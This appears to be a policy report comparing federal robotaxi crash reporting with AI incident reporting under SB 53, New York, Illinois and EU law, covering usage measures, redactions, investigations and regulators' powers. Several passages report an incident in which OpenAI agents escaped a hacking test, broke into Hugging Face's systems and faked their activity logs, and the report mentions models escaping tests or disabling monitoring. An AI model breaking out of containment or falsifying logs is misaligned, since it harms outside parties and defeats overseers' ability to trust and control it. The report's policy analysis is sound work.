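Selective publication is a bigger worry. A company with a poor record has a reason to withhold its mileage, so the public evidence on robotaxi safety is mostly about Waymo. Waymo could also stop publishing if its own results got worse. The IIHS study is a useful second check, but it also used Waymo's mileage, and researchers from the two groups had worked together on a checklist for such studies.

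Teoh and colleagues warn that reading descriptions by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow. They want researchers to be able to download the data and calculate crash rates immediately, as they can with NHTSA's database of fatal crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), which announced the results, also called for improvements to the federal system.

### What a count of zero can show

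Even with good mileage data, a crash rate based on only a few crashes is very uncertain. In Austin, the IIHS study found 2 Waymo crashes in 555,000 miles, or 3.60 per million miles, slightly above the human rate of 3.48. But a 95% confidence interval based on two crashes runs from about 0.4 to 13 per million, so Waymo's cars could have been far safer than human drivers or far more dangerous. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

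Seeing no events still puts an upper limit on the rate. If events happen independently at a constant rate *r* per unit of exposure, the probability of seeing none in *n* units is e<sup>−*rn*</sup>. This probability falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*.

Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, so the upper bound on its fatal crash rate is 3/50, or 0.06 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had a rate of about 0.022. Waymo's record was therefore compatible with a rate nearly three times the human one. To rule out a rate as high as that of human drivers, Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, or about 215 million with only one. Even with its present mileage, Waymo says it can't yet draw a statistically significant conclusion about fatal crashes alone.

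The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose California's first annual summary shows that developers reported no critical safety incidents in 2026. If we treat the year as one unit of exposure, the upper bound is three *reported* incidents a year. If developers detect and report only a quarter of the incidents that qualify, the upper bound on the true number is 12 a year. The table shows how likely a summary with no incidents would be under different assumptions.

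| True incidents a year, on average | Detection share | Expected reports | Chance of no reports in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 37% |
| 1 | 25% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 4 | 25% | 1 | 37% |
| 12 | 25% | 3 | 5% |

An empty summary would therefore be weak evidence that nothing had happened. The calculation may also be too optimistic, since it assumes a steady rate and independent incidents. Developers release new models often, which can change the rate. Thousands of copies of one model also share the same faults, so a long quiet period could end with many incidents at once.

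Whether the state reported zero incidents would also depend on which events it counts. As California interprets its law, a summary listing no incidents for 2026 would be accurate despite the Hugging Face break-in.

### What to use instead of miles

A mile is a good unit for cars because it is the same length for every company and most of the danger comes from driving. AI has no equally good unit. A chatbot can harm someone through months of conversation, while an agent can break into a computer in minutes. The table compares five measures that a regulator could ask for.

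| Measure | Harms it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harm that builds up over time, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot | One user may ask a single question and another may run a thousand agents |
| Conversations | A single harmful answer, such as bad medical advice | Conversations vary greatly in length, and agents may work without any |
| Tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) | Comparisons of total activity across products | A long, harmless summary counts for more than a short, dangerous command |
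| Agent-hours | Unauthorized access, deleted files and other harmful actions | A faster agent can do more damage in each hour |
| Internal runs | Escapes from test environments and tampering with logs | A run may last a minute or a week |

The measure of usage can determine whether the incident rate rises or falls. Suppose customers give an agent one million tasks a year, each taking two hours, and it gains unauthorized access to outside systems 10 times. The developer then releases a model that finishes the same tasks in half the time but uses twice as many tokens, and there are again 10 intrusions in a year. The rate per task hasn't changed, the rate per agent-hour has doubled, and the rate per token has halved. A developer free to choose its own measure would probably report the rate per token, because it is the only one that fell.

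For agents, completed tasks seem the best of these options, because a task is closest to what the customer wanted done. But tasks vary widely, from renaming a file to rebuilding a company's website. A regulator could reduce this problem by separately counting tasks in which an agent had internet access or could run code, so that tasks done without internet access don't make the rate of internet intrusions look lower. This is equivalent to removing freeways from the human crash figures.

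For some harms, dividing incidents by any of these measures of use tells us little. The risk of someone stealing a model's weights depends on where the developer stores them and who has access, and a million extra users may not change it. The risk that someone uses a chatbot to help build a weapon depends on a few people with the intent and the skill, so dividing such cases by billions of ordinary conversations would produce a tiny number with little meaning. For open-weight models, the developer could report only downloads, and one download can serve one person or a whole company.

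The regulator also has to decide what counts as one incident. Waymo's researchers had a simpler version of this problem. In 2022 the United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since many crashes involve two or more vehicles. Waymo counts its own vehicles, so comparing its rate with the lower figure would make its cars look much worse than they are. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident or as about 17,600 hacking actions. Either count could be useful, but the regulator couldn't compare two developers if one reported incidents and the other reported actions.

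Developers already publish some usage figures. In 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced user totals for their chatbots, and Google also announced how many tokens its services processed each month. Companies release such figures when it suits them, mainly to show growth. Readers can't use these totals to calculate rates of agent intrusions or test escapes, because the totals don't separate agents from ordinary chat and don't include internal test runs.

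The AI laws do little to fill this gap. None of the four items on SB 53's incident form concerns the amount of use, and New York's and Illinois's laws follow the same template. Under the EU's AI Act, the criteria for deciding which models pose systemic risk include the number of registered users, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users there. These criteria can affect which developers have to report incidents, but they don't give the regulator a running total of use to divide the incident count by.

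Collecting usage data shouldn't be hard for models that run on a developer's servers. Developers charge many business customers by the token, so they already measure use closely. Agreeing on what counts as a task would take more work. But a regulator wouldn't need exact totals. With only five incidents, chance makes the rate so uncertain that a broad range, such as 10 to 20 million tasks, would be nearly as useful as a precise figure.

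### Whether rates matter for rare disasters

For catastrophes, a single event matters more than any rate. A developer might argue that usage data is therefore unimportant, because the AI laws are mainly about catastrophes. Even if the number of tasks is known exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the rate after one event runs from about one-fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times it. A regulator would have to wait 300 years without a catastrophe before the 3/*n* rule could show that they happen less than once a century. It would learn much more by finding out how one happened, or nearly happened. NHTSA did not need Cruise's mileage to see that a car dragging a pedestrian was a serious problem.

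The argument is much weaker for the smaller incidents that might warn of a catastrophe. Suppose a developer reports 6 escapes from test environments in 20,000 runs, then 9 in 90,000 runs the next year. The count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 3 to 1 per 10,000 runs. A regulator that saw only the counts might criticize the developer while its containment was improving. It might also overlook a developer whose escape rate rose but whose count fell because it ran far fewer tests.

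A falling rate still doesn't mean the public is safer, because total harm also depends on how much people use the system. Waymo's injury crash rate is about 18% of the human benchmark, so its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before total injuries rose. That seems unlikely, since people need only so many rides. AI use can grow much faster. If the number of agent tasks rises tenfold while the rate of serious incidents per task halves, there will be five times as many serious incidents. A regulator worried about catastrophes should therefore look at the count as well as the rate.

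## What companies may keep from the public

Anyone can download the crash reports that NHTSA collects under the Order, but Tesla has blacked out the description of what happened in nearly all of its Level 2 reports. The public won't see the individual AI incident reports that California collects, only an annual summary that doesn't name the developers.

### The three fields a company can claim

NHTSA tells companies in the Order that it intends to publish their answers and gives "no assurance" to the contrary. It reasons that police forces and its own crash databases already make most such information public. A company may claim confidential business information (CBI) for only three fields:

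- the version of the driving system
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain
- the narrative, a description of the crash in the company's own words

The original Order had the same three exceptions, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2021). NHTSA also removes personal information before it publishes the data each month.

The software version can show whether crashes followed an update, and the design domain answer shows whether the system was running where its makers meant it to. The narrative gives the order of events, which is mostly missing from the rest of the form. In July 2025, for example, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin hit a metal fence at 8 mph, and someone suffered a minor injury. According to the narrative, the car had stopped and wouldn't move, so a remote operator took over and drove it up a curb into the fence. Without the narrative, the facts suggest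 that the software was driving. The form has a field for the type of driver, but IIHS asked NHTSA to make that field distinguish between remote driving and remote advice.

### How a claim works

A company can claim that its version or design domain answer is confidential by ticking a box on the form, and the public copy then shows a redaction notice in place of the answer. For the narrative, the company must also put brackets around the words it considers confidential. If it omits the brackets, the claim is invalid and NHTSA may publish the whole narrative.

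The company must separately email NHTSA's Office of the Chief Counsel a letter justifying its confidentiality claim, a signed certificate, and both versions of the report. The Chief Counsel decides whether the information qualifies. But the monthly data leave out anything a company has claimed as confidential business information, so a company with a weak claim can still keep information from the public until NHTSA rejects the claim.

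Companies can make similar claims about what they tell investigators later. In March 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for data on eight reported crashes. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asked the Chief Counsel to protect everything in the reply that the company had marked confidential.

### Who redacts

Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance crash reports, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, an investigation by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, last updated in October 2026. Tesla has reported nearly 4,000 of these crashes, so about four narratives would be readable. It also redacts the other two fields in virtually all of its reports. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

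Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal describe the same pattern as Electrek, a persistent critic of Tesla's secrecy. In a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), they wrote that Tesla was the only company that regularly redacted crash details, and they asked why the agency allowed it.

Until May 2026, Tesla was the only ADS operator to hide every crash narrative, while Waymo, Zoox and the others published detailed accounts. That month, Tesla refiled its reports on all 17 of its robotaxi crashes without redactions, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*.

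The new narratives made Tesla's software look better in some respects. In six of the 17 crashes, another road user hit a stationary Tesla. In two more, including the one with the fence, a remote operator was driving. But cars driven by the software also hit a metal chain, a trailer hitch and an electrical pole. For almost a year before the narratives came out, the public could not tell these crashes apart, and Tesla's critics could assume the worst about all of them.

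### The Washington Post's lawsuit

The Washington Post sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and challenge a refusal in court. FOIA exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption can cover information that a company customarily keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy. The agency must also show that releasing the information would foreseeably cause harm.

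A federal district judge in Washington, D.C., ruled on March 25, 2026, and neither side won outright, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026).

| Information the Post wanted | Result |
|---|---|
| Tesla's software versions and narratives | NHTSA may withhold them |
| Tesla's design domain answers | NHTSA had not shown that release would cause harm, so the dispute continued |
| Information from other manufacturers | NHTSA had not justified its redactions |
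| Exact crash locations | The privacy interest looked slight, but the judge needed more information |

The judge accepted that publishing the versions and narratives would harm Tesla competitively, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The Post had argued that Tesla owners can already see data about their own cars on their phones or touch screens, but the judge found that this didn't make the combined data public.

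Two parts of the judge's reasoning matter for any new reporting system. The judge considered how Tesla treated its own information, not how the industry did, so the fact that Waymo and Ford publish their narratives didn't help the Post. The judge also found that Tesla had reasonably come to rely on NHTSA "routinely" granting its confidentiality requests, with few exceptions. Each request the agency granted therefore made the next one harder to refuse. NHTSA could weaken the reliance argument for future crashes by announcing that it will no longer grant requests to withhold whole narratives.

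In an earlier dispute with a different outcome, a federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that NHTSA couldn't withhold key crash data collected through its older early-warning program, according to Automotive Fleet's *Appeals Court Rules Government Can't Withhold Car Accident Data from Public* (2008).

### What reporters could still work out

A redacted Tesla report still shows the city, month, time, type of road, car model and speed before the crash. Electrek's reporters convert the time to the local time zone and compare these details with local news stories about fatal crashes. They accept a match only if no other crash that month fits. They also request records from the police.

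By mid-October, Electrek had listed nine fatal crashes that the authorities had described without mentioning driver assistance. In one, in Clute, Texas, police suggested the driver had a medical episode. Tesla's report showed that its system was in use and the car was traveling at 104 mph. Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported on November 18, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, that an ongoing investigation had identified three more.

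This method can show that a system was in use but not what it did. In Lake Mary, Florida, and Mesa, Arizona, other vehicles hit 2020 Tesla Model 3s that had stopped in live freeway lanes, killing the Tesla drivers. Both reports gave the speed as 0 mph and the system as engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons the cars stopped, as Popa (2026) pointed out in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. People outside Tesla and NHTSA can't tell whether the software stopped the cars, the drivers did, or something broke, or whether both cars were running the same software version.

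The method also depends on press coverage, which is much better for deaths than for nonfatal injuries. According to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla reported a record 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, only four of them fatal. Most of the other 232 may have no matching news story.

### Whether the redactions are justified

Tesla argued in court that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, which would harm it financially, according to the car news site The Drive. The argument has some merit, because rivals could learn from thousands of narratives which situations Tesla's system handles badly, and from the version numbers which updates helped. But they couldn't calculate a crash rate for each version, because NHTSA doesn't collect mileage. Waymo has also published its narratives for years while expanding quickly, so disclosure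 can't be ruinous for every company.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* accepted that some technical details may be trade secrets, but argued that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" be confidential. IIHS asked NHTSA to stop companies from redacting entire narratives and to give clearer guidance on other redactions. For example, it saw no reason to leave out road names, which NHTSA's other crash databases include. Its researchers' method for excluding trivial contacts wouldn't work for a company that redacted every narrative.

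The Virginia and Texas transportation departments were among those who raised concerns about the published data in 2026. NHTSA replied that states can download the public files, and that federal law forbids it to give them confidential business information. A state deciding whether to allow a robotaxi service therefore has only the public data from these reports, unless it requires companies to report to it directly.

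Consumer Reports and IIHS have the better argument about the narratives. Under the Order, companies are already supposed to keep their confidentiality claims narrow and bracket the confidential text, so they can withhold a sensor's specifications while still disclosing that a car ran a stop sign. It is hard to believe that almost every sentence Tesla has written about almost 4,000 crashes is a trade secret. NHTSA could fix much of this by enforcing those instructions, though after the March ruling Tesla would probably challenge the enforcement.

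### Individual AI incident reports are secret

SB 53 exempts entire incident reports from California's public records law, along with developers' summaries of risks from internal use and reports from whistleblowers. Under the Order, reports are public by default, and a company must request confidentiality field by field. A newspaper seeking incident reports in California would therefore have much less to argue about in court than the Post did.

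Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

New York takes the same approach, with its first annual findings due in 2028, and Illinois, which follows the same template, probably does too.

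In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain, including source code. Neither of the Act's reporting duties provides for a public incident database or an annual summary. People can request documents from the Commission under the EU's general access rules, which allow it to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

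Developers and victims can still disclose incidents themselves. The public knows the details of the Hugging Face break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts. If OpenAI had reported it only to California and Hugging Face had said nothing publicly, the public might have learned only that one unnamed developer had reported one incident.

### Whether an anonymous summary can work

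Removing names works well for NASA's aviation reports because there are so many pilots and flights that readers usually can't guess who wrote a particular report. Only a few companies develop frontier models, though, and their most serious incidents are likely to attract attention.

If California receives two reports in a year, and one concerns an event like the Hugging Face break-in, the state could describe them in several ways.

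| Wording of the summary | What readers learn | Who could identify the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developers reported two incidents | Almost nothing about the danger | Almost nobody, from the summary alone |
| Developers reported two incidents, both involving deception during internal use | The type of failure and where it occurred | Perhaps competitors and former employees |
| In July, a model in a hacking test altered its activity logs and broke into another company's systems | Enough for other developers to check their own tests | Anyone who follows the news |

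The most useful wording in an incident report is also the most likely to identify the incident. Electrek identified individual crashes among thousands using little more than a city, a time and a speed. If only two AI incidents were reported in a year, a month and a short description could be enough to identify one.

Statistical agencies often deal with this problem by hiding small numbers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention doesn't show counts of nine or fewer deaths for individual states and counties in its public mortality database. If California applied the same rule to AI incidents, its summary might contain no numbers.

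Publishing only the total number of incident reports would still have some value. If journalists knew of five serious incidents and the state had received no reports, lawmakers could ask whether the definition was too narrow or developers weren't complying. The state could also publish how many reports it had received from the public and how many of those it had investigated, since neither figure would identify a developer. But totals can't help engineers at other companies prevent the same failures.

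### Why AI has a stronger case for secrecy

Publishing a crash narrative rarely helps anyone cause another crash, but publishing a report on stolen model weights could lead to more thefts. The report might describe a security hole that the developer hasn't closed yet, and other developers might have the same one. This reason for secrecy weakens once the developers have fixed the hole.

Dangerous capabilities are harder to handle because the danger may last indefinitely. If a model gave someone useful help with a biological weapon, the report might include the prompts that got past the model's safeguards. Those prompts might work on other companies' models, and developers can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded. The government may have good reason to keep such details secret permanently.

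Secrecy might also encourage developers to report. SB 53 requires them to explain why an event qualifies, and that explanation could help a plaintiff's lawyer. If the state published it, a developer with a borderline case would have another reason to decide that the event didn't qualify. If the reporting triggers were more factual, like the Order's, states could publish more without discouraging as many reports.

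Publication might still make reports less candid. The robotaxi companies that publish their narratives give plenty of detail, but outsiders can't see what they leave out. A company may omit embarrassing facts even from what it gives the regulator, as Cruise did when it failed to mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

The main problem with secrecy is that outsiders can't check whether the reporting system works. Electrek noticed that a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, was missing from NHTSA's data, and the crash appeared in the next release. Tesla may have been about to report it anyway, but the public data let people see the gap and watch for the report. Nobody outside government could do the same for an AI incident in California. Outside investigators can help, but they usually depend on the developer for access. A small state office with no independent critics could miss a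 pattern for years, or accept poor reports without anyone noticing.

### Publishing some of each report

The arguments for secrecy are mostly about technical details, so states could publish the basic facts of each incident and restrict the rest. The public record might give the developer's name, the date, the type of event, whether the model was in internal use, what harm occurred, and whether the developer had contained the problem. A restricted section would hold the prompts, the security flaw and the model's exact methods. In the Hugging Face case, the public record would have shown that OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems, but not how they did it.

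The public part should include a few sentences of narrative that the developer can't claim as confidential. Otherwise AI developers could withhold the narrative, as Tesla has done in its Level 2 reports. SB 53's "short and plain statement" would be a good basis for this if the law required it to cover the main facts. For the technical section, the state could borrow SB 53's rule for the safety documents that developers publish. Developers may redact those documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows and keep the unredacted text for five years.

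Naming the developer in public reports would be the most disputed requirement, since it could discourage companies from reporting borderline events. One compromise would be to name developers only when an incident affected someone outside the company. Those people can usually go public anyway, so naming the developer would reveal less that might have stayed secret. Public reports of escapes that never left the developer's network could omit its name, although readers would sometimes guess it.

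States could also release the technical section after a delay. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A state could use the same period and extend it only if the developer showed that the flaw was still unfixed or that the details would help someone build a weapon. The developer would have to renew its claim to keep the section secret, whereas under the Order a redaction can stay in place for years without anyone reconsidering it. The state would need staff who could judge these claims, and a developer might delay a repair to postpone publication.

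Vetted researchers could see more than the public does, and see it sooner. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers access to some internal data from the largest online platforms. For AI incidents, a handful of specialists could read the full reports in a secure setting and publish general lessons after a security review. Independent specialists would be hard to find because many people who understand frontier models work for the developers or receive funding from them.

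Regulators could share reports with each other without publishing them. SB 53 lets California's attorney general and emergency office send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. It doesn't mention regulators in other states or countries. Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows exchanges of confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

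This would be particularly useful because a large developer may have to report the same incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU. IIHS found that duplicate reports of the same crash under the Order often contained different information. If a developer told New York that a model had disabled its monitoring and told California only that a test had gone wrong, an official who could read both reports would know what to ask next.

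## What happens after a report is filed

After a report is filed, officials need the authority to get answers to their follow-up questions. NHTSA can require a company to answer questions, with daily fines if it refuses. It can also investigate possible safety defects and order a recall. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services none of these powers. The office can read the AI incident reports it receives, summarize them and pass them on.

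### From report to recall

The crash form gives NHTSA's staff little more than they need to decide which crashes to follow up. For anything else, such as video or the timing of a traffic signal, they go back to the company. For example, after several crashes in Dallas and Austin involving robotaxis running Avride's software, NHTSA reviewed video of each crash. The cars had moved into the path of neighboring vehicles and failed to slow for stopped ones.

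When crashes appear to share a cause, the agency's Office of Defects Investigation opens a preliminary evaluation to check for a possible safety defect. It publishes a notice that describes the incidents and often lists the report numbers, so outsiders can look them up. It then sends the company a list of questions with a deadline. According to the trucking magazine Land Line, the office moves to an engineering analysis once it has enough information to suggest the problem may be real and significant. After that, it either closes the case or seeks a recall.

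Most companies recall a product themselves before NHTSA orders them to. Before ordering a recall, the agency must let the company dispute the defect, and the company can then challenge the order in court. For driving software, the remedy is usually an update. NHTSA can later open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked.

### Two investigations that began with reports

On May 13, 2024, NHTSA began investigating Waymo over 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. The opening notice, NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), lists 18 reports filed under the Order about collisions with objects such as gates, chains and parked vehicles. The agency found the remaining incidents in public sources. In some of those, cars drove in oncoming lanes or entered construction zones without hitting anything, so Waymo had no crash to report.

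NHTSA sent its first questions on May 23 and cited seven collisions with chains or gates. According to its second letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), sent on June 11, the agency had already found incidents beyond the original 22. Waymo later told the agency about nine more collisions with such barriers. Waymo says in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that it had identified the problem and was working on software updates before the investigation began. It released the decisive update on November 7, 2024, and had installed it in every car by December 26. It filed the recall, covering 1,212 driving systems, on May 12, 2025, more than four months after finishing the repair.

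NHTSA closed the case that July, after 14 months. It cited this recall and an earlier one that followed a collision with a utility pole, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). By then the agency had 367 incidents on file, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The other 258 were not crashes, so the Order would not have required companies to report them. Some of the increase may reflect another year of driving, but an agency that relied only on crash reports would have seen a much smaller problem.

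The effect of the reports is less clear. If Waymo's account is right, the company would have fixed the software anyway, though perhaps more slowly. The investigation at least left a public record of the defect and the affected software versions.

The other investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that relies on cameras. NHTSA opened it on October 17, 2024, after Tesla had reported four crashes in poor visibility. By March 18, 2026, the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Seven of the nine came from reports under the Order, and Tesla itself supplied the other two. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect that glare or something in the air was impairing its cameras, or warned the driver only just before impact.

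The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it on June 27, 2024, and the next day began work on an update to the software that detects when the cameras can't see properly. The timing suggests that preparing the report, or the analysis behind it, prompted the work, months before NHTSA opened a case. But Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes, and NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. Tesla also described gaps in its data labeling, which NHTSA believes could have led Tesla to underreport these crashes.

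NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis in March and began examining six more recent incidents (NHTSA, 2026). On July 2 it sent Tesla 24 requests, with answers due on August 12 and daily fines for not responding. One request was for everything connected with an internal Tesla document whose title means roughly "radar saves us", according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and the document may show that its staff knew what cameras alone would miss, which a crash report would not have revealed. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result.

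### What other sources add

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while students were getting off. It hit nobody, so the Order didn't require a report. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 because of one news story (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

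Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behavior to a software release from August 2025. Cars sometimes stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software classified them as blocking it. Waymo finished installing a fix on November 17 and filed a recall of 3,067 systems on December 10. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query because most of the incidents it had identified took place after the fix. The query covers nearly 2,900 robotaxis, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). If NHTSA had stopped counting incidents when Waymo announced the repair, it might have thought the problem was solved.

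On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into comma.ai, which sells a device that owners add to an ordinary car to steer it and control its speed. In five crashes, cars using the company's openpilot software ran into stopped or slow vehicles, and two of the crashes killed three people in total. NHTSA learned of the crashes from reports under the Order, a consumer complaint and its own contacts with police, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. The agency listed five report numbers, four of which Electrek found in the public data. Openpilot is open source, and comma.ai's report on a fatal crash in Louisiana suggests that the device was running third-party software. Developers of open-weight AI models may similarly have to answer for a version that someone else changed.

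NHTSA opened a separate investigation of Tesla's FSD for running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. It began with 58 incidents, 44 from complaints to the agency and 14 from the Order and the media. Of the 58 incidents, 14 were crashes, and 11 of those came from the Order and the media. Complaints revealed far more of the dangerous driving that hadn't yet caused a crash.

### Fewer people to investigate

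NHTSA expects about 9,100 new reports a year, or around 36 every working day. If each took 15 minutes to read, one or two people could read them all. Investigations take far longer, and the agency has lost many of the staff who might do them.

NHTSA had 805 employees in fiscal 2024, up from 675 the year before, according to Fortune (2025). Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that staffing peaked at 790 in 2024 and had fallen 30%, to 554 active employees, by January 2026. Senator Maria Cantwell said the office that oversees automated vehicles had at one point been down to four people (Transportation Today's *Congress members warn ‘gutting’ NHTSA puts Americans at risk*).

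The government has defended the cuts. In February 2025 a NHTSA spokesman said the agency was still much larger than it had been four years earlier. However, it now has fewer people than it did in 2023. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in July 2025 that the department had not cut any safety-critical employees, according to Claims Journal's *US Auto Safety Agency Shedding More Than 25% Of Employees* (2025). None of the staffing totals shows how many defect investigators remain.

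NHTSA appears to number its preliminary evaluations in order each year, so the case numbers give a rough idea of how many it opens. The Tesla visibility case, opened in mid-October 2024, was number 31 for that year. The school bus case, opened on the same date in 2025, was number 13. By mid-November 2026, the agency had reached only number 9. The decline may have causes other than staffing, such as different priorities. At least three of the nine concern automated driving: those into Avride, comma.ai and a Waymo car that struck a child near a Santa Monica school. The agency therefore seems to have protected this work better than the rest.

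### What the receivers of AI reports can do

The bodies that receive AI incident reports have very different powers.

| Body | Can it demand records? | Can it investigate? | Can it order a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, for comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's emergency office | Not under SB 53 | It can only review reports | No |
| California's attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Yes | Only through a court |
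| New York's DIGIT office | Unclear | Unclear | Apparently not |
| New York's attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Yes | Only through a court |
| Illinois's emergency agency | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Illinois's attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Yes | Only through a court |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, including by testing the model | Yes, on the Commission's behalf |

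The attorneys general get most of these powers from general laws against fraud and unfair business practices. They can subpoena a developer's records if they suspect it has broken the law. A regulator looking for a defect doesn't need that suspicion, so NHTSA could ask Waymo about its cars' collisions with gates and chains without accusing it of anything.

Illinois has the simplest arrangement of the three states because its attorney general receives incident reports directly. In California, the reports go to one part of the government, and the lawyers who can demand records work in another. New York also separates the office that receives reports from the lawyers who can demand records, although its attorney general now has a unit for the RAISE Act.

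The AI Office's powers are the closest to NHTSA's. It can require documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, with fines for refusing. These powers are still new, so there is little experience of how the office will use them. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, established on June 1, can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, which allows it to investigate, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents.

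### An inquiry on the company's terms

No government body had published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by the end of August. The most detailed account came from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate. OpenAI limited their review to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although, according to Mission Local, it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem.

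Those are roughly the questions NHTSA would ask first. The researchers could describe what the agents did, and without them the public might never have heard about the faked logs. But the researchers couldn't say what OpenAI's managers knew in May or whether the managers should have stopped the test. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for records and got little.

According to The Next Web, the inquiry also used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to have an OpenAI model read the activity of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. The credits were worth about a sixth of what NHTSA estimates its whole crash reporting program costs the industry each year. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report for METR, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied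 so heavily on AI.

OpenAI could choose the questions because nobody else was in a position to insist on different ones, and the next developer could refuse an inquiry altogether. This doesn't mean that OpenAI influenced the findings, some of which were embarrassing. The company deserves some credit for inviting investigators in, and a stricter inquiry might not have happened at all.

### The lawsuit and SB 813

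California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack, and on November 16 the state sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That sounds like a claim of negligence or unfair business practice, which doesn't depend on a missed report under SB 53. If the state is relying on its Unfair Competition Law, as its attorneys general often do, a court could order OpenAI to change its practices as well as pay penalties.

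A lawsuit also lets the state demand the documents that METR and Redwood agreed not to look for, including records from May. But suing is a slow way to find out what happened. California sued four months after the attack, and a dispute over documents could take many more months. Meanwhile, other developers may be running similar tests with the same weaknesses.

SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would instead require California's Government Operations Agency to certify, by January 1, 2028, independent organizations to test frontier models. The legislature passed it at the end of August 2026, but it is unclear whether Governor Newsom signed it. Certification could establish that the testers are competent and independent, but it would not by itself give them access to a developer's records after an incident or settle who pays for the computing.

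### Whether a weaker receiver gets better reports

People may report more candidly to an office that can't punish them, such as NASA in its aviation program. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning and for holding companies to account.

Like NASA, California's emergency office lacks the ability to follow up on reports. But the reports it receives name the developer, and it can pass them to other state agencies. The attorney general can also penalize a large developer for failing to report. A developer's lawyers therefore have nearly as much reason to be cautious as if they were writing to the attorney general, and California gains little candor by giving up the ability to follow up.

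A report may have some value even if the receiver can't order a fix. NHTSA didn't order a recall in any of the car cases. Waymo and Tesla had both started work on their software before the investigations opened, so recording and reporting crashes may prompt some repairs without further action. But both companies knew that NHTSA could act, and might have moved more slowly otherwise.

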